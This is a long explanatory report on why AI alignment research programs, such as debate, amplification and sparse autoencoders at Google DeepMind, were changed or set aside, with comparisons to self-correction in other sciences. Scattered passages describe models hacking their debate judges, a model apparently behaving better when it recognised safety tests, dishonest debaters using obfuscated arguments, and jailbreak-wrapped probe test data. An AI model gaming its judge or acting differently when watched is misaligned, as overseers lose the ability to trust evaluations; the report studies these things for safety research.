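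Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, in a way that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play. Researchers had known about the theoretical problem for years, and changed course when they saw dishonest debaters win by exploiting it.

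All four questions have a clear answer in this case. The researchers tested the proposal's prediction that honest debaters would win under suitable rules, and wrote down what the result meant. They then changed their work because they thought the next steps needed theory or experiments on machine learning systems, and that more human debates would teach them less. They rejected a central claim because of the evidence but still thought debate could be useful within limits. They wrote only that the problem "might be" a significant obstacle for AI debaters.

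### What became of amplification

Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer, and nobody can tell this from a good split without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. One of the researchers promised, in the discussion of the debate results, to write a separate post about this. A later reader who couldn't find the post asked whether the problem explained why interest in amplification had declined so much, but apparently nobody answered.

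Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. That year, a reader of his 2018 essays asked whether iterated amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm. The reply, evidently from Christiano, still called amplification "a plausible algorithm" for training superhuman systems. But it said that the models' capability now seemed to limit the size of the question trees, and that the method may not be able to access some of a model's knowledge.

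These limits led Christiano to imitative generalization, a method intended for what a model has learned by finding patterns in data. For instance, a model might predict from thousands of examples that a bridge will fail, but have no step-by-step argument for the prediction. Christiano considered the new method continuous with amplification and based on very similar assumptions. He did not think it handled every case either, and by late 2021 he was looking for the hardest cases it would fail on.

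He had discussed some of amplification's limits before 2018, but could not tell then whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change. His reply also explains why he did not wait to see how often the problem arose in practice. He would propose a training strategy, look for any possible situation in which it would fail catastrophically, and then try to repair it. He acknowledged that this was a choice about method, and that most researchers cared more about whether an algorithm works in the real world. One of those researchers could have read the same debate results and continued working on amplification.

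According to the LessWrong page for *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, the original essays introduced amplification as a research program rather than a finished solution. Replacing the algorithm therefore did not mean abandoning the aim. Christiano explained in writing why he set the method aside, and other work on scalable oversight adopted the idea of using easier questions to build supervision for hard ones.

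In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as MIRI noted in its newsletter. He had moved on from amplification about three years earlier, so the appointment can't explain why he did.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the same general problem, ended that year for different reasons. OpenAI launched the team in 2023 to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years, and disbanded it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike's complaints were about the company's priorities rather than a failed method. He said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A former colleague told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

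### Writing out the whole argument

After leaving OpenAI for Google DeepMind, Irving and two colleagues, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers only a fixed number of small questions, however long the problem is.

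In outline, one AI writes out its full reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. For example, a company could train a model to draft contracts by showing a human rater a few sentences from each contract, as long as a second model had looked for the worst sentences. For their main results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that human judgement can be partly random, so the same question may get different answers.

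The theorem rests on the demanding assumption that the debaters can produce the entire argument in a form that a careful person could check, given enough time. This avoids obfuscated arguments because the honest debater can go through the finished text and find the bad step. It also accepts the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why researchers wanted to go beyond this limit. An AI may have a short argument that satisfies another AI, while the version a person could follow is too long for any system to write. Using the short argument to explore the long one brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

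### Betting on the weak points

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went back to splitting questions but gave the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks the question into a few smaller claims. An estimator gives a probability that each claim is true, without having to say where any mistake is. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

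Suppose a dishonest prover makes four claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. The prover can only pick one at random, and probably picks a true one, for which the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover again hides the flaw among four smaller claims, the error falls to about 6 points, and after five rounds to about 0.1. The prover therefore has little to gain from a flaw it can't locate. It loses if nobody can find the mistake, whereas in earlier versions of debate the honest side lost.

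Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep any dishonest prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. This result does not require the argument to be robust, but an honest prover can count on winning only if two further conditions are met.

One is that the prover can correctly answer every question that its own breakdown raises. The other is stability, which limits how much errors in the smaller claims can affect the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer, then

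probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ · ε

and ρ must be small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, chosen at random, would just remove the majority. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be correct, one error in a random place is enough. Each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 1,000.

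Larger values of ρ require a more accurate estimator because they lower the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. The theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The estimator's work also grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten.

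The protocol therefore stops a dishonest prover from benefiting from an obfuscated argument, but an honest prover with a correct but delicate argument may lose too, because the judge still can't distinguish the two kinds of argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is right to reject delicate arguments when the judgements are fuzzy. That seems sensible for medical evidence, but mathematical proofs and computer programs often depend on every step.

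One commenter, apparently Barnes herself, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it solved the original examples. She pointed out that a judge who rejected every argument that might be obfuscated would also be safe from deception, and that the difficulty had always been accepting the honest ones. How much the protocol improves on that judge depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows yet. The researchers showed that enough independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but people may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent.

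The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined as authors. The revised paper, from July 2026, claims to "mitigate" the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) later described a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable problems.

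### Debates between language models

Once language models could argue passably, researchers could use them in experiments previously run with people. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies from 2023 and 2024, which together used human and AI judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants often succeeded by obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

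Other results are less favourable. An earlier experiment found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. People often corrected wrong beliefs, particularly when they had not been confident in them, but weaker AI judges did not. This matters because a company that trains a model on millions of debates will need AI judges for most of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about weak judges, as its title indicates. In July 2026, researchers who had trained models on debate games reported that the models' proposals became more accurate, but that the models also learned to hack the judge.

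These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Beating a consultant by a clear margin is a lower standard than the one at OpenAI, where researchers looked for any strategy that let a dishonest debater win reliably. The debates are also short. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that models could manage only a couple of turns of this kind of argument before their accuracy decayed, whereas people can debate for hours. He did not expect a superintelligent system to have that limitation. A strategy that depends on long, complicated arguments could easily be absent from today's experiments but become common later.

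### Who works on debate in 2026

Irving has worked on debate the longest. After working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave the importance of coordination as one reason. In 2026 he and others from the institute helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that lists the theory and testing of amplification and debate among its interests. Two of his co-authors on the prover-estimator debate paper are at Google DeepMind and three are at American universities.

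He has not claimed to have solved the problem that Barnes found. He told 80,000 Hours that the team at OpenAI had found and fixed one flaw after another until it got stuck on obfuscated arguments, and added, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." By then he had co-authored both replies to the problem.

Some other recent papers question whether debate theory has been proving the right things. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that researchers should study what a system can learn from debates, since PSPACE describes only which answers a debate could certify. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can tell the truth about the question while choosing evidence that misleads the judge about something else. *How to Avoid Debate* looks for ways to check an AI's work without an opponent.

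Resolution expects that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years. Roughly the same belief led MIRI to part with its agent foundations team, but Resolution drew the opposite conclusion about theory. Its founders hope that AI systems will do much of the mathematics and experimental work quickly enough to matter, and they want to raise between $100 million and $150 million initially. They also write that all of their research bets could fail.

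## Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a disappointing result and explained how its work would change, much as Barnes and Christiano had done with debate. The team, led by Neel Nanda, tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, and it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In an April 2024 progress update, it said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

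### Concepts as directions

A single activation in a network tends to respond to several unrelated things, so people usually can't interpret the network by looking at its activations one at a time. The idea behind steering would explain this: the network represents each concept as a direction among its activations. A list of 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The network can therefore store more concepts than it has activations, with little interference between them as long as only a few are present at once.

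To make a steering vector, researchers have to choose a concept first. They use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions without saying in advance what these should mean. It has a large dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. One part, the encoder, takes a list of activations *x* and gives each feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. The other part, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the training loss as

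loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (number of features in use)

The first term is the reconstruction error, squared for each activation and summed. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty rises with each additional feature used. Earlier versions penalized the total strength of the features instead of their number.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). On some word the activations are (3.1, 3.9). The autoencoder could use only the direction (0.6, 0.8), at a strength of 5, and get (3, 4), with an error of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. It could also combine the other two directions and get exactly (3.1, 3.9). If λ is 0.5, the loss is 0.52 for the approximate answer and 1 for the exact one, so training favours the approximate one. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so training favours the exact one. Training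 also adjusts the directions themselves, so that a few at a time can rebuild as many different activations as possible.

The training loss doesn't measure whether people can understand a feature, so researchers have to check afterwards. They usually collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Some features match recognizable concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list a feature that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

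Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder could list every concept a model uses, not just some striking ones. They might then be able to check the list for deception or hidden goals.

### Looking for harmful intent

The DeepMind team had no list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found. When the team typed an arbitrary sentence into a public browser of features, the ones that activated often had no clear explanation. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) describes how the team tried to evaluate SAEs without such a list. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not.

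The researchers chose the task of recognising harmful user requests, even those wrapped in a jailbreak. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Training a probe in effect means finding the one direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

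The team did not expect the autoencoder to outperform a linear probe on prompts like those in the training data, because the probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect and the autoencoder learns without labels. But a probe that can use every activation may also pick up accidental patterns, such as harmful prompts happening to be shorter in the training set. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features, such as one for violence and one for danger, should be less prone to this, so the team predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

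The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful. For example, a training prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contained, while a prompt in the harder test might ask the model to repeat such a request in capital letters.

The team measured how often a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes with around twenty features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoder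 further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another comparison suggests that this was partly because the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are on the same scale as the scores above, the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly on unfamiliar prompts rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

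The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. When they looked at which features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, one feature seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well without learning anything about harm. They corrected this and similar flaws before making the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder.

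However, that advantage may not be unique to autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team, found flaws in datasets about as well with simpler methods. They also tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and made the tasks harder by using few examples or wrong labels. Probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat the alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

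### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues announced that the team would make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They did not think the harmful-intent result justified this by itself, but other researchers had reported poor results on steering models (in *AxBench*) and on making them forget dangerous knowledge. The successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat simple methods. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

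The team also wrote in the post that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and did not consider them useless. It still expected them to help explore mysterious behaviour in models, and encouraged others to find out why SAEs failed and whether the faults could be fixed.

The team was unsure why its prediction had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help much. The autoencoder might have missed some of the relevant directions or learned them badly, which better training might fix. Or it might have captured misleading patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, so that a probe would not favor the right features. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Meehl described this problem, but here the researchers listed the possible explanations themselves and had enough data for others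 to debate which were correct.

Sam Marks, who later co-wrote Anthropic's account of the persona selection model, thought the experiments were valuable but tested the wrong thing. In his view, they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however well autoencoders work. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand, probes built on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than ordinary probes.

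Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied if the autoencoder had come close. He took the large gap as a sign that it had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoder was poor. He also stressed that he had changed his mind because of several failed tasks and known faults in the method, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment.

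One reader, Marks, suggested that the autoencoder may have found the model's own concept of harmful intent, which might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. If so, predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would better test whether features are the concepts the model uses. But a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs to detect harm as people define it, so the original test was fair for that purpose. The objection is therefore a better defense of the theory behind autoencoders than of spending more money on them.

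### A framework, a method or a priority?

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions came through unharmed. The linear probe even gives it some support, since a single direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. (This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses that direction.)

The evidence was much worse for the hope that sparse autoencoders would recover a model's true set of concepts. Smith and colleagues wrote that current versions were clearly far from doing this, and they doubted that a true set even exists. One problem they cited was "feature absorption", in which a feature for a general concept fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different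 features. This is another reason for doubt, because two training runs should learn the same features if there is one true set and the method reliably finds it.

In March 2025 the team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders because of evidence about how useful they were, but it kept them as a tool. Some of that evidence also counted against the most ambitious claim people had made for the method.

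The Google DeepMind team predicted that probes built on a few features would generalise better, and tested this. It wrote in March that the result was the opposite of what it had expected from good autoencoders, and in December that the prediction seemed "by and large" to have been false. It then moved most of its effort elsewhere. In this report's terms, the team rejected one prediction on evidence and set aside basic research on autoencoders, which others continued.

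### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that in each of the negative results, researchers knew which concept they wanted and used an autoencoder to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. They had other good tools for this, because they could collect labelled examples or write a prompt. Autoencoders look better when nobody knows which concept matters. For instance, researchers used one to find which concepts predict how many people click on a news headline. Anthropic used a closely related method to find which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

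This distinction fits the evidence quite well, and DeepMind's team came to a similar view. But Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in, so it needs new successes to support it. It also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues mention increasingly positive results on known concepts, and DeepMind's team has cited a study in which autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse than the alternative when all the text was in English.

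It is also unclear how autoencoders compare with other ways of discovering things. In reply to Marks, a commenter who was evidently on the DeepMind team compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without guidance. Such algorithms can give a useful first impression but often divide the data in awkward places. The commenter was not sure that autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the model. Marks agreed with much of this and said he had always treated autoencoders as a fancy kind of clustering. He had also found that an ordinary search for relevant documents did well in a game where researchers had to discover a model's hidden goal, a task on which autoencoders had at first looked impressive. He conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably did have to change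 their minds a good deal.

### The pragmatic turn

When Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda had already stopped hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this the whole team's position. The team would now choose problems that matter for making AGI safe, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

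The team criticized its earlier work more strongly in the statement than in the March post. In 2024 the researchers had mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt activations for a given number of features. They improved this accuracy, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. They now thought they had made "significant tactical errors" and could have learned much faster from practical tasks.

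Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had spent years working on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

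Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", the team answered "Maybe?" and then agreed that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. One reason it gave was disappointing progress. Even large autoencoders left substantial errors, and still larger ones revealed new concepts that had been part of those errors. The team also wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and considered AGI in two to five years likely enough to favour work that could help by then. It could not rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment. This broader retreat was a judgement about what to pursue, whereas the team had moved away from autoencoders mainly because of test results.

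Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagreed within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. He also reported that his group could now explain simple language model behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A 2022 explanation of a behaviour of roughly similar complexity had involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models that are easier to interpret. One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head, and that a more modest version of the goal would be hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one.

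DeepMind's team also continued to supply autoencoders to others, releasing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It includes autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, along with related tools for following a computation from one layer to the next. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic research on such tools was no longer a priority, but the release was still a large investment. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The team trained the new autoencoders for chat models on ordinary text first and then on a little chat data, following a recipe from the March post.

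By the middle of 2026, the team was publishing on other subjects. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the page that collects its reports, lists new work on how models behave when they know they are being tested, on AI agents that look for differences between models, and on how fine-tuning gives Gemini its safety properties. None of the new titles mentions autoencoders. The team has also dropped "Mech" from the page's title, which once included "Mech Interp", short for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internal workings.

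### Why the team could retreat in public

The linear probe was nearly perfect and took very little compute, so the information was clearly there to find and the autoencoder's result was hard to explain away. If the probe had scored 0.70 and the autoencoder 0.65, the team could have said that harmful intent was too difficult for any method and waited for better models. Autoencoders also take a lot of compute to train, so even a tie would have been disappointing. A baseline that took little compute also decided the outcome of Turner and Kurzeja's steering project at the same company.

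The researchers could also move to other work, using their skills on steering, probes and the other problems they took up. Six of the eight people who signed the March post also signed the December statement. They could call their past work a mistake without anyone losing their job, whereas MIRI's decision about agent foundations had put a team out of work. They were not disowning their own invention either, since much of the excitement about autoencoders had begun with Anthropic's results.

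The team could report its failure more easily because it did not have to write a paper about it. The March post collected short pieces that the team thought unsuitable for a paper, and some sections still contained reminders to add missing links. Forum moderators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a longtime sceptic of the field thanked Nanda for writing the statement and added that "most people pivot quietly."

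The goal of complete reverse-engineering never had a test like this. Nobody had named a task that work toward it should succeed at by 2025, and according to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available. Because the scores are all the same, they can't show whether one approach is failing or the whole field is at an early stage.

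## Why researchers move on without a retraction

The sceptic who thanked Nanda for his candour was probably right that most people change direction quietly. The cases so far suggest several reasons. A framework may depend on its founders and stall when they leave. Founders may have too much to lose by admitting an error. A deadline or a shortage of money may force a decision before the evidence is clear, or the AI systems that a framework describes may go out of use. Other sciences offer some evidence on how much each reason can explain.

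### When a field loses its leading scientist

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on American medical and biological research. From a list of 12,935 eminent scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

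The study defined a dead scientist's field without relying on who cited whom or who worked together. For each paper that the scientist's laboratory published in the last five years of the scientist's life, software found other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. For one paper from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, on how budding yeast forms spores, it found 72 related articles. Each such cluster counted as a small field, for a total of 3,076.

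Fields also grow and shrink for other reasons, so the economists matched each field that had lost its leading scientist with fields whose leading scientist was still alive. A matching field had to start from a paper published in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, by a scientist no more than five years older or younger than the one who died. The economists compared how the number of articles changed in the two groups after the death, leaving out the dead scientist's own papers.

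Articles by the dead scientist's co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched fields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the articles, so the field as a whole did not shrink and may have grown slightly.

Most of the additional articles came from people who had published little or nothing in the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The increase was largest, about 38%, among articles that later ranked in the most cited 1%. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They doubt these famous scientists deliberately kept others out, because only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel, and another three had edited a journal.

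Some of a field's work therefore does seem to stop when its founder leaves, but the field recovers if enough other people work in it. Alignment frameworks often have very few other contributors. If former collaborators had written 80% of the articles in a field instead of 11%, the same two percentages would mean a fall of about 15%. For shard theory, the collaborators' share was probably closer to 80% than to 11%.

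Evidence from deaths is hard to apply to job changes. The economists studied deaths because a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with how well the field is going, but people often resign or switch topics because the work has stalled. If a framework declines after its founder leaves, disappointment with the work may have caused both the departure and the decline, and the founder's absence may have made no difference.

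A founder who has moved on can still come back, or can answer critics and revise old claims, as Turner did after he stopped developing shard theory. His continued presence may have discouraged others from taking it over, or it may have kept some interest alive. Outsiders may also take a founder's departure, unlike a death, as a sign that the theory failed. These effects work in different directions, so we can't use the study to predict what happens when a founder changes jobs. Simulator theory comes closest to the pattern in the data, since janus stopped developing it and researchers at another organisation took up the subject with newer methods.

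The matched fields also give a reason not to read too much into decline. In both groups, activity peaked about two years before the death, or before the corresponding date for a living scientist, and then fell. The method probably produces some of this pattern, because a narrow topic defined around a recent paper tends to be busiest at about the time the paper came out. Still, fields often shrink while their leading scientist is alive and working.

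It is also unclear whether a founder's departure is bad for science. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier draft that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". They are more cautious in the published article, because a leading figure can help a young field settle on shared assumptions and methods. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, since they wrote more about the dead scientist's subject and less about their own.

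### Losing confidence in private

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", which she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). They invited psychologists to submit statements about a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted because of a mistake they took responsibility for. Rohrer recalled in Social Science Space (2021) that almost everybody agreed such a project was urgently needed, but barely anybody submitted a statement. After repeated requests, the organisers had 13 statements.

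They also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% were not sure whether their case counted. The researchers asked those who had lost confidence about the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases (about two dozen of roughly 140) were public in any form, counting conference remarks and social media posts.

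The 44% figure is not a reliable estimate for scientists in general. The organisers recruited through social media and mailing lists, some of them for people interested in research methods, and researchers with a doubtful finding may have been more willing to answer. The gap between private doubt and public statement is more informative, because it appears even among people willing to discuss the subject.

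This gap helps in interpreting a founder's silence. If founders of alignment frameworks behave like these scientists, an outsider would start with a 44% chance that a particular founder has lost confidence. If the founder then says nothing, the chance falls to (0.44 × 0.83) / (0.44 × 0.83 + 0.56), or about 39%, because 83% of those who lose confidence also say nothing. This assumes that nobody announces a loss of confidence they haven't had. The 44% could be quite wrong for alignment, but silence would still be weak evidence that a founder believes the theory, as long as most people who lose confidence keep quiet.

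People whose doubts were not public could give several reasons:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| Unnecessary, because the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

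The most common reason people gave was that they weren't sure enough, and this is also the reason that applies best to frameworks. If people answered honestly, embarrassment matters less than one might expect. They may not have been entirely honest, even with themselves, since uncertainty is a more comfortable reason than fear. Julia Strand, who wrote one of the 13 statements, had a specific error to report. She had published a finding that a pulsing circle on a screen made it easier to understand speech in noise, but later found that a timer delay in one condition of her program had produced the effect. She could name the fault, correct the numbers and publish a replacement article.

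The founder of a framework can rarely point to an error as definite as a faulty timer. Soares could not say whether MIRI's undisclosed research had failed because of the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject, and he was unusual in publishing anything while he was still unsure. The survey asked about findings, which are much smaller than frameworks. Even so, some respondents did not know how to classify themselves, because they had lost confidence in their explanation but not in the effect, or in the effect but not in the theory. The founder of a framework with nine theses could have the same difficulty with several of them.

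Rohrer and colleagues suspect that researchers overestimate how much correcting their own work would damage their reputation, because psychologists reacted well to recent self-corrections. For example, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. When Uri Simonsohn's reanalysis overturned the finding, they joined him in publishing the correction. The experience led them to a new line of research in which many teams separately analyse the same data. But researchers who expected a hostile reaction may never have come forward, so these cases don't show that everyone would be received well.

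### A reversal in the open

MIRI's early history includes a much larger public admission than any of these. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In the early 2000s he concluded that this was wrong, and the institute changed its mission from hastening such AI to making it safe. He later wrote at length about his earlier view as a serious mistake.

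Argument must have been the main reason he stopped assuming that a machine that knew what was right would want to do it. No AI system of the time was intelligent enough to test that assumption. His later position rests on the distinction between being good at reaching goals and having good ones. A stronger chess program, for example, finds better ways to win, but its goal is still to win. He could also draw on examples of brilliant people who behave badly, but these had been available to him all along.

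An argument can be a good reason to reject a theory, and Yudkowsky's reversal was a full rejection because he said a central claim was false and the work changed as a result. However, it left less for others to check than a failed experiment would have. Someone can still maintain that intelligence and morality go together, and no measurement from that period will settle the matter. The fullest account is also his own, written several years later, and people often remember changing their minds as a tidier process than it was.

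The admission may have been easier for Yudkowsky because he could keep his subject and his institute, and the work now looked more urgent. The case for building advanced AI soon assumed that it would be good by default. If it could be catastrophic, the world needed people who understood the danger, and he was already one of the few people working on the subject full-time. A founder who concludes that a framework has no value has much less to move on to.

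### Money and deadlines

Lack of money explains little in the alignment cases where finances are public. MIRI was not short of funds when it gave up its undisclosed research or parted with its agent foundations team. But funding can matter earlier, by affecting how many people join a line of work. In the study of scientists who died, government grants followed the same pattern as articles. After a death, former collaborators' work drew on about 23% fewer new awards, and other people's work drew on about 12% more. In the fields of the most cited scientists, outsiders' articles increased by about 19% where the scientist's collaborators held a small share of the grants and by about 9% where they held a large share. The economists warn that comparisons like this last one show only a correlation.

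A deadline better explains why alignment researchers stop. When Soares argued for dropping slow projects, he expected the whole field to be too late in ten years. Biologists have grant deadlines, but they seldom expect that of their subject. The belief that time is short can also explain why alignment researchers stop without a retraction. Rohrer and colleagues point out that correcting old work takes time away from new work, and that peers are less likely to regard a correction as a real contribution. Losing that time seems worse to someone who thinks only a few years remain.

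Yet a short deadline also makes a written account of the failure more valuable to everyone else. If a second group spends three years on an approach that has already failed, it uses up a tenth of the time in a field that has thirty years left, but more than half in one that has five. The founder has to do the work of writing the account while other people get most of the benefit, so founders will tend to write too few of them even if they all take the deadline seriously.

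### Systems that go out of date

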